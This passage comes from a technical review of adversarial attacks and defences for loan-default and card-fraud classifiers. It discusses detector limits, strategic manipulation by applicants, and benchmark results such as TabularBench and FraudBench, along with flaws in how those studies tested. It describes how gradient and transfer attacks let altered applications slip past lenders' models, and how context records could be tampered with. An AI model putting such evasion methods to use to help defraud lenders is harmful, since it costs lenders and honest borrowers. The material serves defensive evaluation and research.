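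Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors for images, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector for CIFAR10 photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against changes of total length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of length 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, although *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already described how to bypass ten detectors. Certified defences, whose robust accuracy is backed by proofs, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier reached 39% against changes of 4 brightness levels, and the best certified detector reached 37% against changes of 8.

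Known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For example, the bound that Tsipras and colleagues proved for classifiers holds for detectors if the attacker can move every feature by 4η, twice as far as in the original bound.

### What the theorem leaves open

A detector may still cover changes twice as large as a classifier can, which matters to a lender worried about exaggerations of $10,000 rather than $5,000. It may also run quickly where the equivalent classifier would be too slow to use.

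The proof requires a distance that is the same in both directions and never longer than a route through a third point. An attacker's costs often don't meet these conditions. For example, overstating an income may take a forged payslip, while understating it costs nothing. The theorem as it stands does not apply to budgets defined by such costs, so in those cases it neither supports nor undermines a claim about a detector.

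Detection also changes when the firm can examine many records together. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues' *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) sets no limit on how much an attacker can change an input, and lets an attacker with full knowledge of the model submit anything. Their algorithm trains a classifier on past cases, then receives a batch of new cases without labels. It looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the past cases but disagrees on many of the new ones, abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats. If a fraudster finds one payment that gets through and repeats it a thousand times, each copy looks normal, but a second classifier can disagree with the first on the whole cluster, which leads the algorithm to abstain on those payments. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors on the new cases and abstentions on ordinary ones both become rare as the data grow.

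This method would suit an overnight review of loan applications better than a card payment that needs an immediate answer. Its guarantee also assumes that the correct answer depends only on the record, which is false when two applicants both state $71,000 and only one is telling the truth. If the best available classifier has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. With η at 4%, that is about 20%, ignoring constants.

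In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) add limits on computing power and prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a single attack that fools every defender who has far less computing power than the attacker. Tramèr's theorem does not apply to their defence, which only has to flag the attacker's batch at a different rate from ordinary batches. The guarantee is weak. In one version, either the defence misclassifies at most 54% of the attacker's inputs, or the two flag rates differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a difference could reveal that an attack is under way, but not which payments belong to it.

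### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose a payment firm handles 1,000,000 transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent, as in the European card data. A detector that catches 90% of the 1,700 frauds and flags 1% of the 998,300 genuine payments raises 1,530 true alarms and 9,983 false ones, so its precision is 13%.

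Manipulation is rarer than fraud, because many thieves use a stolen card without tailoring the payment to the model. If they tailor one fraud in ten, and the firm wants to find only those, there are 170 cases among the million. The same detector finds 153 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, and precision falls to about 1.5%. In general,

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of cases the firm is looking for, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. When s is tiny, f matters far more than r. With recall fixed at 90%, the formula gives:

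| False-positive rate | Precision when seeking all fraud | Precision when seeking manipulated fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 94% | 60% |

For half of its alarms to be correct, a detector of manipulated fraud could flag only about one in 6,500 payments that are not manipulated fraud. Published detectors have much higher false-positive rates. One image detector that Tramèr examined had a rate of up to 20%, which would mean up to about 200,000 false alarms per million payments.

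Reviewing flagged cases pays for itself if the detector's precision exceeds the cost of a review divided by the loss prevented by stopping a fraud. If a review costs $5 and stopping a manipulated fraud saves $400, the break-even precision is 1.25%, so 1.5% is just enough. But an adaptive attacker lowers the detector's recall, while honest customers trigger as many false alarms as before. If recall drops to 30%, precision drops to 0.5% and the firm loses money on its reviews. A claim of "reasonable accuracy" therefore means little without the recall against adaptive attackers, the false-positive rate at which the tester measured it, and the share of manipulated cases the firm expects.

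Detection may work better in lending. If 5% of 10,000 applicants misstate their income, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 450 true alarms and 95 false ones, for a precision of 83%. A lender seldom knows the true share, though, because loans approved on misstated income look like any other approved loans.

### Attackers who respond to the rule

The arithmetic above treats the attackers' behaviour as given. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, instead modelled fraud detection, spam filtering and similar tasks as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains. The moves come in this order:

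1. The firm trains a classifier as if nobody were manipulating the inputs.
2. The adversary, who knows the classifier, finds the cheapest set of changes that gets a malicious case through. The cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. If it exceeds the gain from getting through, the adversary leaves the case alone.
3. The firm, which knows the adversary's costs and gains, builds a new classifier against that strategy.

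In the third step, the classifier takes each case that looks innocent and works out which malicious cases an adversary would have altered to look exactly like it. It then adds the probabilities of those malicious cases to the probability that the case is malicious. A loan application that only just clears the threshold would therefore become more suspicious, particularly if its stated income is the easiest detail to inflate.

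Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on a mailing list with 2,412 genuine emails and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to about 20 words to each message. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no genuine email. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

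These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and the adversary knows the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about it to evade it. The advantage also depends on whose turn it is. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game run for many rounds, it never settled. Words the spammer added became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them until they became innocent again, then went back to them. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, describes a similar response in payments, where fraudsters learn that a huge transaction attracts attention and make several smaller ones instead.

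Only malicious cases change in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, but *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone alter their input. One player, Jury, publishes a rule. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and may alter the input at a cost. Jury wants to classify people by their original inputs. Contestant's payoff, before that cost, is 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, so Contestant alters the input whenever doing so turns a refusal into an acceptance at a cost below 2.

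Suppose approval raises an applicant's utility by 2, and each $1,000 of overstated income lowers it by 0.1 because the applicant has to keep the lies consistent and risks exposure. Applicants will then overstate their income by up to $20,000 to get approved. A lender that wants to approve people who earn more than $60,000 should therefore publish a threshold of $80,000. Everyone who earns more than $60,000 will find it worthwhile to meet that threshold and nobody else will, so the lender sorts applicants correctly even though many of them lie.

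Hardt and colleagues prove that this approach works for *separable* costs, which have the form

cost of changing x to y = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Here c₁ depends only on the original record and c₂ only on the altered one. The lender then needs only a threshold on c₂, and it can find a nearly optimal one efficiently from past cases. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can in general find even a rule that is merely better than nearby rules.

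The lender also has to know the costs of manipulation. A field experiment in Kenya measured them, but most lenders would have to guess. On data about review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when its cost function was somewhat inaccurate and there was little manipulation.

A lender can partly choose who moves first. One that rarely updates its model moves first and applicants respond to it, while one that retrains constantly responds to the applicants. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) gives examples in which both sides prefer the applicants to move first.

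Adversarial training is the extreme case of such a game, in which the opponent gains from any mistake. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, argue that this assumption makes it needlessly cautious. On CIFAR10, their adversarially trained network classified 79.8% of clean images correctly, against 93.1% for an ordinary one. Its accuracy was 45.5% against an opponent who wanted any error, but averaged 69.9% against opponents who each wanted one particular wrong answer per class. Training only against errors that an opponent wants reduced clean accuracy less. This suits lenders, who know that applicants want approval, but a developer who guesses the incentives wrongly may fail to train against a real attacker.

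### The burden on honest applicants

When the lender publishes an $80,000 threshold, an applicant who earns $70,000 can get the loan only by lying, even though they deserve it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) turned this problem into a general objection in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve it. For an honest applicant, this might be the cost of opening extra credit lines to raise a score.

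Their theorem applies whenever looking like a better borrower costs more the larger the improvement, and looking like a worse one costs nothing. Without manipulation, the most accurate rule accepts anyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. Any rule that is more accurate than this one once people manipulate must set a higher threshold, which always increases the burden. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and each 0.1 of apparent repayment probability costs 0.4. Applicants can then gain from raising their apparent probability by up to 0.25, so the lender does best with a threshold of 0.75. An applicant whose true probability is 0.6, who would have been accepted at no cost under the old threshold, must now spend 0.6 to be accepted.

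The burden also falls unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold therefore widened the gap in burden between the two groups, and it widened further if raising a score cost Black borrowers more. The difference in scores comes from the data, but they assumed the costs, so the study doesn't show how large the gap in burden is in practice.

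Instead of going to the extreme, the lender could set a threshold somewhere between the two or raise it gradually as people learn to game the rule, as Milli and colleagues recommend. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) supports a lower threshold for a different reason. The standard model assumes that every applicant knows the rule and responds perfectly. If some never manipulate and others misjudge the rule, the most accurate threshold is lower, and so is the burden. This helps less against organised fraudsters, who have more reason than ordinary borrowers to learn the rule.

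Another reply is that the lender can check what people say. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, object that earlier models leave a lender only one response to a field that is easy to fake, which is to give it less weight. That hurts the honest applicants whom the field would have helped. In their model, the lender also audits. Applicants stop faking a field when

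p × Δ ≥ D

where p is the probability of detecting the fake, Δ is what the applicant loses when caught, including the loan, and D is what faking saves compared with the best alternative.

In one example, an applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2 and risk a penalty of 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. At a 40% detection rate, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. The turning point is 20%, where the expected penalty (0.2 × 2 = 0.4) equals the saving from faking (0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4). Above that rate, the lender can rely on stated assets again without raising the approval threshold for everyone.

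Audits also make mistakes, and a false accusation harms an honest applicant. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore recommend the least auditing that deters faking, since more would add false accusations without preventing more lies. A lender that does not bear that harm has a reason to prefer severe penalties with few checks, which deter as well as mild penalties with many and cost it less, but do more harm to the people it wrongly accuses.

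Deterrence works best on applicants with something to lose. A thief with a stolen identity can't qualify honestly and loses only the loan when caught. If the loan is worth 1 and the fake costs 0.2, then D is 0.8 and Δ is 1, so the lender would have to detect 80% of fakes, instead of 20%, to deter the thief.

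## Experiments on public loan and card data

There are theoretical limits to what hardening can achieve, but researchers can only find out how close a lender's model comes to them by measuring it. Most published measurements use public data, mainly Lending Club loans and European card payments from 2013. Researchers alter the records themselves and count how many wrong decisions the model then makes.

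### Five neural networks on Lending Club loans

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, tested more than 200 neural networks on five tasks. One task was to predict default on 1,220,092 Lending Club loans, a fifth of which defaulted. Their attack, CAA, first follows gradients and then runs a genetic search. It can't change the 19 fields that Lending Club controls, and it must satisfy the rules that relate fields to each other. A budget limits the overall length of the change.

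Because applicants want approval, Simonetto and colleagues alter only loans that ended in default. Their "robust accuracy" is therefore recall under attack, the share of all bad loans that the model still refuses.

Of the five networks, TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism also found in large language models. RLN tunes a separate penalty for each of its weights, VIME is first trained to fill in hidden values, and STG learns which input fields it can ignore.

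| Network | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN. The attack got nearly every bad loan past the ordinary versions of these models but changed few decisions by the adversarially trained ones. The training helped VIME far less, and the adversarially trained STG and TabNet refused fewer bad loans than the ordinary versions, with or without an attack.

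A lender could not have predicted these differences from the clean results. The ordinary networks all had a ROC AUC between 0.71 and 0.72, about the same as XGBoost's 0.72, yet their recall under attack ranged from zero to 53.6%. STG may have started out more robust because its switches let it ignore some fields, and changing an ignored field does not help an attacker.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked the same ordinary networks and got results within three percentage points of the earlier study's. Their attacks also cut XGBoost's recall from 67.9% to 10.3% and a random forest's from 64.6% to 27.5%. Neither study hardened the tree models, although lenders often use them.

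### Collapsed models and synthetic data

The attack caused little of STG's fall in recall from 53.6% to 12.1%. The hardened network refused only 15.6% of bad loans before anyone altered them, and the attack removed another 3.5 points. Its ROC AUC had slipped only from 0.709 to 0.679, so it still ranked applicants almost as well as before, but the level of its scores had changed and no longer suited the decision threshold. A lender could reset the threshold and recover most of the lost recall, but would then have to run the attack again, because the 12.1% applies only to the old threshold.

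TabNet went further and approved every applicant. Because four in five borrowers repay, its accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 59.0% for the hardened TabTransformer. A lender comparing the two on accuracy would have chosen TabNet, even though it screened out no defaulters.

Synthetic data made some of these models more robust to attack. Simonetto and colleagues trained programs to imitate the real loan records. One of them, CTGAN, trains a generator of fake records against a network that learns to tell them from real ones. Another, TVAE, compresses real records and rebuilds them with random variation. The researchers added one synthetic record for every real one in each batch, and the attack then altered half of the real records and half of the synthetic ones.

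Because the test covers only bad loans, a model can also improve its result by refusing more people. The published accuracy and recall are enough to calculate how many good borrowers each model refused. Each cell in the table gives recall under attack, followed by the share of good borrowers refused.

| Network | Ordinary | Hardened | Hardened with CTGAN | Hardened with TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
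| TabTransformer | 7.9% / 38% | 70.3% / 45% | 78.5% / 54% | 66.5% / 40% |
| RLN | 0.0% / 37% | 63.0% / 39% | 54.3% / 46% | 64.3% / 38% |
| VIME | 2.4% / 36% | 10.4% / 35% | 76.8% / 53% | 66.1% / 39% |
| STG | 53.6% / 36% | 12.1% / 6% | 81.2% / 58% | 67.8% / 39% |

The highest recall, 81.2%, came from a model that refused 58% of the people who would have repaid. With TVAE data, all four networks reached a recall of 64% to 68% while refusing about as many good borrowers as the ordinary versions did. The TVAE results are better evidence for adversarial training, because very little of the gain came from the networks being stricter.

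Synthetic data was no substitute for adversarial training. Without adversarial training, RLN's recall under attack stayed below 1% whichever program supplied the synthetic records. No single source of synthetic data was best for all 20 combinations of network and task. Cutmix, which simply mixes the fields of two real records with the same outcome, came first in 7 of them. It is unclear why synthetic records help at all when the real training set already holds about 915,000 loans.

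Simonetto and colleagues examined the synthetic data for the cause of the collapses. They compared records from WGAN, a program whose data had led to a collapse, with records from TableGAN, whose data had not. Statistical tests found no pattern that would explain the collapse, and a classifier trained to separate the two sets did no better than chance. TabNet also collapsed after adversarial training on real records alone and after ordinary training on several kinds of synthetic data, so the cause may lie in how this network trains. After adversarial training with data from a program called GOGGLE, TabNet caught 100% of bad loans under attack, but only because it refused every applicant.

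In 2025, Djilani and colleagues still used a hardened STG as their example of a robust model for Lending Club loans. Its recall under attack was 81.5%, close to the original result with CTGAN data.

### Training on one attack, testing on another

In a Lending Club study published in September 2026, Niewzwaag and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested whether training against one attack protects against others. They started with 396,030 loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 40 small steps, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves a record across the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise randomly sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories.

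Niewzwaag and colleagues trained each kind of model in six ways: on clean data, on each of the four attacks separately, and on a mixture of all four. They then tested every model on clean data and on each attack, giving 90 combinations of model, training data and test data. For each combination they ran five rounds of cross-validation, using a different part of the data as the test set each time.

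The ordinary models lost only some of their ranking ability. Under FGSM, the ROC AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.904 to 0.862, and its recall on bad loans fell from 75.8% to 65.0%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, the model approved roughly 1,300 more bad loans under attack. PGD gave identical figures, as expected, because a single FGSM step is already the best attack on a linear model.

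DeepFool looked milder by ROC AUC, at 0.870, but it cut recall to 56.2%. It pushes a bad loan just past the threshold, which changes the decision but barely changes the loan's rank. A lender that monitors only ROC AUC would underestimate this attack.

The ROC AUC figures for the transformer show the general pattern:

| Training data | Clean test | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
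| Clean | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM protects against PGD, and vice versa, because both attacks follow the same gradients. Neither helps against random corruption, where the hardened transformers score slightly below the ordinary one. Training on random corruption doesn't help against gradient attacks. Training on the mixture ranks first or close to first in every column, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it to lenders that don't know which attack to expect.

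They also conclude that hardening only slightly reduces the clean performance of the neural network and the transformer. The ROC AUC results support this, and the accuracy of the FGSM-hardened transformer even rose, from 82.4% to 84.6%, because it approved more people and most people repay. But its recall on unaltered bad loans fell from 75.9% to 68.4%, so it approved about 900 more of them in each test set. As with STG, a new threshold would probably restore much of the lost recall.

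### An attack that gives away the answer

The transformer hardened on FGSM has a ROC AUC of 0.901 on clean loans and 0.980 on attacked ones. An attack should at best leave a robust model's performance unchanged, so an improvement this large suggests a problem with the test.

The FGSM-hardened neural network approves 88.8% of the loans that borrowers repaid, both on clean data and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. Only random corruption changes the figure, to 85.6%. The three gradient attacks push records towards the "fully paid" class, and since they leave the approval rate for repaid loans unchanged, they evidently altered only loans that ended in default. Any trace of alteration therefore identified a record as a bad loan.

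Adversarial training can raise ROC AUC without teaching the model anything about credit when FGSM perturbs only the bad loans. FGSM moves every mutable numerical field in those loans by the same fixed amount. The model trains on thousands of records with this shift, all labelled as defaults, and learns that the shift means default. ROC AUC goes up because the shift makes bad loans easier to tell apart from good ones.

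Niewzwaag and colleagues explain the jump in much the same way. They write that the fixed change creates a shift that the hardened model learns to recognise, which makes altered defaults easier to separate. Yet they still call these models highly robust to FGSM and PGD. Real applicants would not produce such a recognisable shift, because good borrowers exaggerate too and nobody has to overstate every field by the same amount.

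A fair test must also use a new attack designed for each hardened model, because an attack designed for the old model may be useless or even counterproductive against the new one. Niewzwaag and colleagues do not report whether they did this, but their logistic regression results show that they did not. In a linear model, a new attack moves each field in whichever direction favours approval, so it can't make any applicant look worse. Yet FGSM raised the hardened model's recall on bad loans from 71.0% to 86.8%, which means the model rejected about 1,950 bad loans in each test set that it would have approved without the attack. The attack must have been designed for a different model, presumably the ordinary one.

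The same arithmetic suggests the defence is easy to evade. Against a linear model, FGSM adds the same shift to every bad loan. If that shift lowers scores in the hardened model, the opposite shift raises them by the same amount, except in fields already at their limits. An applicant might then gain by stating a lower income or a higher debt ratio. Recomputing the attack on the hardened model would have revealed this.

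The smaller gains from DeepFool training are also doubtful. The logistic regression trained on DeepFool examples caught 76.5% of bad loans on clean data and 81.3% under FGSM, but a fresh FGSM attack cannot raise a linear model's detection rate. Niewzwaag and colleagues, who reported these figures, regard the gains as genuine because DeepFool leaves no fixed pattern to recognise.

Random corruption avoids both problems because it alters good and bad loans alike and does not depend on the model. Here, training on the matching noise raised ROC AUC by 0.002 for logistic regression, 0.018 for the neural network and 0.015 for the transformer. Mixed training kept most of the gain for the neural network and the transformer. These are the study's most trustworthy figures on hardening, but they cover random noise, not deliberate manipulation by loan applicants.

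TabularBench also altered only bad loans, but it avoided this problem. Simonetto and colleagues restore the original record when an attack fails, so recall under attack can never exceed recall on clean data.

### Two versions of the same loans

The two studies also report very different clean ROC AUCs for predicting Lending Club defaults, about 0.72 in one and 0.90 in the other, which is a very large gap for credit scoring. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the dataset contain fields that leak the outcome and make prediction trivial, so they built their own version from the raw records. Niewzwaag and colleagues started from a prepared subset and removed the loan's issue date to prevent leakage. Another field may have leaked the outcome, though the gap does not prove it, and a lender should not expect a ROC AUC of 0.90 from application data.

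Data leakage would also distort the attack results. If a field that the attack can't change reveals the outcome, the model will rely on that field and appear more robust than it would be in use.

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated their whole experiment on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform, and the results fit this suspicion. Clean ROC AUC was only 0.70 to 0.71, close to the figure in TabularBench, and the attacks lowered it more than they had on Lending Club. The ordinary neural network's AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and to 0.545 under DeepFool, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On Lending Club, either attack had lowered the AUC of the same kind of network by less than 0.03.

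Robustness again transferred weakly between gradient attacks and random corruption on Prosper. The strange improvement under attack also recurred, since the experiment used the same design. The FGSM-hardened network scored 0.705 on clean loans and 0.811 on attacked ones. The transformer's score rose only from 0.699 to 0.712, and logistic regression's from 0.695 to 0.701. Repeating the test on a second dataset can show that a pattern isn't specific to the first, but it can't correct a fault in the shared test design.

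The attack budget is a tenth of each field's range, so its size also depends on the data. The highest income in the raw Lending Club records is about $8.7 million, so without filtering the attack could add $870,000 to an applicant's income. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values but give no cut-off for income. Larger permitted shifts are easier for a hardened model to detect.

### Smaller gains against fresh attacks

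*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, a December 2025 paper by the independent researcher Samruddhi Baviskar, avoids both faults of the Twente test. Its attacks use the current parameters of the model being tested, and they push the model towards the wrong answer for both good and bad borrowers. The model is a small neural network trained on a credit-default dataset that the paper doesn't name. The attack budget is 0.05 on standardised fields.

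| Model | ROC AUC, clean | ROC AUC under PGD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.077 |
| Hardened on PGD | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.077 |

The hardened model ranks borrowers slightly better throughout, but the attack reduces its ranking performance by just as much. The abstract's claim that adversarial training recovers a substantial part of the performance lost to the attack therefore does not hold for ranking. The improvement of 0.008 on one dataset could also be due to chance, and the paper gives confidence intervals only for the comparison between clean and attacked data.

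Calibration improved much more. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the borrowers it rates at a 20% risk of default actually default. Under PGD, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates was 8.1 percentage points for the ordinary model and about 3 for the hardened one. This improvement is useful to a lender that sets interest rates or loss reserves from the predicted risk, but it does less to stop manipulation, since an attacker who wants approval only needs to get the application across the threshold.

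The paper also reports that the attack raised the expected loss on the whole portfolio by 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. Expected loss here is the predicted chance of default times the amount at stake. An attack that pushes every prediction towards the wrong answer makes good borrowers look riskier, and because good borrowers usually outnumber bad ones, the expected loss tends to rise. Applicants who want approval would instead make themselves look safer, so the predicted loss would fall while the actual loss rose. A lender that checked for manipulation by watching for a rise in expected loss would therefore miss it.

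Although the paper presents its method as suitable for card fraud as well, it reports no separate results for fraud.

The gains against fresh attacks range from almost nothing in this study to more than 60 percentage points of recall for TabTransformer. The two studies differ in data, network, attack and measure, so they don't show which difference explains the gap. A lender therefore can't rely on someone else's experiment to estimate how much it would benefit.

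### Attacks that carry over between models

Experiments on public data suggest that keeping a model secret is not enough to protect a lender or card issuer. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the European card payments. The regression caught 92% of frauds in the test set, though only 17% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. They then used FGSM to alter the frauds it had caught, and its recall fell to 56%.

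Thirty-six altered frauds evaded the regression, and 34 of them also evaded the random forest, even though the attack had not used the forest, which has no gradients to follow. Before the attack, the forest had misclassified only five of about 57,000 test payments. A firm that runs two models side by side so that one catches what the other misses may therefore gain less than it expects.

The experiment shows that the two models share weaknesses, but a fraudster could not carry out this attack. To protect cardholders, the publishers of the data replaced 28 of its 30 fields with principal components, which are mathematical combinations of the original fields. FGSM changed every component by 2.2, the amount by 2.2 euros and the time by 2.2 seconds. Nobody can tell which merchant, country or purchase history would produce such a record, or whether any would.

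A weak attack can make a model look robust. Recall stopped falling at 56%, even when Fok and colleagues raised the budget above 2.2. If the computer rounds a fraud's predicted probability to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the record. The remaining 56% would then be frauds that the attack never altered. This is more likely than the explanation Fok and colleagues suggest, that larger changes may push frauds into regions where further changes no longer affect the decision. That can't happen in a linear model, because a larger step in the right direction always lowers the score further. Fok and colleagues tested no defence.

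Loan data give a more realistic picture of transfer, because the attack has to obey the rules of the records. Djilani and colleagues built attacks on one model and tried them on others, again measuring recall on bad Lending Club loans:

| Attack built on | Recall of XGBoost | Recall of random forest | Recall of STG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.9% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| The same model | 10.3% | 27.5% | 52.6% |
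| VIME | 10.2% | 6.5% | 62.1% |
| RLN | 11.8% | 7.8% | 63.7% |
| STG | 58.5% | 55.4% | not applicable |

Adversarial examples crafted against a VIME network trained on the same data can harm XGBoost as much as a direct attack does. Against the random forest, they work even better than a direct attack, probably because an attacker can use gradients to guide the search on a neural network but has only trial and error on the forest. The 27.5% measured under the direct attack therefore overstated the forest's robustness fourfold. A tester who has only one attack for tree models should also try attacks transferred from neural networks.

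Attacks transfer poorly between STG and the other models in either direction, possibly because STG relies on different fields.

Most of these attackers had a large advantage because their substitute models were trained on the target's own training data. A fraudster would have to collect similar records, which is easy for Lending Club's public data but much harder for a bank's private records.

The earliest of these studies shows how a small technical mistake can make a vulnerable model look safe. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) attacked an XGBoost model trained on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applications. Three standard attacks failed every time because the attack software used a refusal threshold of 0.5, while the model refused applications with a risk score above 0.192. Each attack therefore stopped as soon as the score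 fell below 0.5, when the model would still refuse the application.

All three attacks succeeded every time with the right threshold, even when Cartella and colleagues barred changes to fields such as age and credit history. For one application, the attack needed to change only the status of the applicant's checking account, which cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. Like *Foe for Fraud*, the study did not test a defence.

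### Models that need no training

Lenders may soon use *tabular foundation models*, which are transformers for tabular data that a developer has already trained on many artificial tables. The lender doesn't train the model further. It supplies the new application along with several thousand past loans and their outcomes, called the context, and the model uses these examples to predict the new loan's outcome. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with a context of up to 10,000 loans.

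TabPFNv2 and TabICL proved about as easy to fool as XGBoost. On Lending Club loans, recall under attack fell from 59.7% to 9.0% for TabPFNv2 and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL. Attacks built on VIME cut recall to 9.9% and 8.8%, respectively. Doubling the permitted size of the changes to the inputs made little further difference.

An attacker can also use a foundation model as the substitute for another lender's XGBoost model, which takes relatively few records and no training. On Lending Club this works only moderately. An attack built on TabPFNv2 cuts XGBoost's recall to 32.7%, while one built on VIME cuts it to 10.2%.

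The context offers a new place to put a defence. Djilani and colleagues call theirs adversarial in-context learning, and it leaves the model's parameters alone:

1. Split the past loans in the context into several parts.
2. Attack the loans in one part, while the model uses the other parts as its examples.
3. Put the altered loans back into the context with their correct outcomes.
4. Do the same for each part in turn, then repeat with a new split, always starting from the original records so that the changes stay within the budget.

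The model's final set of examples includes people who look slightly too good and default. In the best case, this raised recall under attack on Lending Club from 9.9% to 41.2%. Ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the parameters, helped less. The test attack had a budget of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the attack used in the defence, so the improvement does not depend on the attacker staying within the limits used in training.

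The result is still only half of the hardened STG's 81.5%, but a lender could respond to a new kind of manipulation by rebuilding a context of 10,000 loans, whereas a conventional network would need retraining. However, anyone who can insert records into the context can weaken the defence. Djilani and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the context.

### What public data cannot show

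The Lending Club data contain only approved loans, so rejected applicants are missing, both those who lied and those who were honest. No field records who misstated their income. Some of the "clean" records must therefore already contain false figures, which the attack in these experiments exaggerates further. Researchers can measure the effect of changing a field by a given amount, but not how many borrowers misstate their data, which fields they change or by how much.

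The data also lack the costs and checks an attacker would face, such as a request for payslips. In the experiments, any change within the budget is free. This can make an attack look easier than it is. It can also hide easy attacks, because someone with a convincing forgery may change a field by far more than the budget allows.

The gaps are wider for card fraud. The European data cover only two days, in fields that nobody outside the original project can interpret. They can't show a thief testing stolen cards over several weeks, or a fraud team changing its rules in response. A test set made from one fifth of the data contains fewer than 100 frauds, so catching or missing a single fraud changes recall by about one percentage point.

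One study, by Cartella and colleagues, suggests that attacks may succeed less often in practice than on public data. Their attacks on the German loans succeeded every time. They then used a substitute model to alter 44 frauds and submitted them to a fraud-detection system in live use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but accepted only six.

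## Experiments on how the stress test is designed

The same model can look safe or defenceless in an adversarial stress test, depending on how the tester handles impossible records. The tester can let the attack produce impossible loans, discard those loans afterwards, or make the attack obey the rules of a loan record from the start. Zeng and colleagues designed the FraudBench benchmark to measure how much this choice matters. They kept the attack, its budget, the models and the data the same, and changed only how they handled impossible records.

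### One attack under four sets of rules

The attack is CAPGD, a version of PGD for tabular data. It takes ten steps and can change each field by at most 0.1, which means 0.1 standard deviations for a numerical field.

Take a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The instalment formula gives a monthly payment of $332.14. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,000, the payment must fall to $298.93. Zeng and colleagues treat this rule in four ways:

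1. They ignore it. The attack changes the payment like any other field, so the record may end up with a loan of $9,000 and a payment of $340.
2. They run the same attack, then discard every finished record that breaks a rule, including this one.
3. They enforce the rule during the attack. After each step, the software overwrites the payment with the amount the formula requires, here $298.93, and the next step starts from the corrected record.
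4. They enforce the rule and add a mask, which cancels any change to a field that isn't mutable, such as the number of accounts on file at the credit bureau.

Categorical values need a similar correction. If the attack changes a card's type from Visa to 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard, the software sets the largest number to 1 and the rest to 0.

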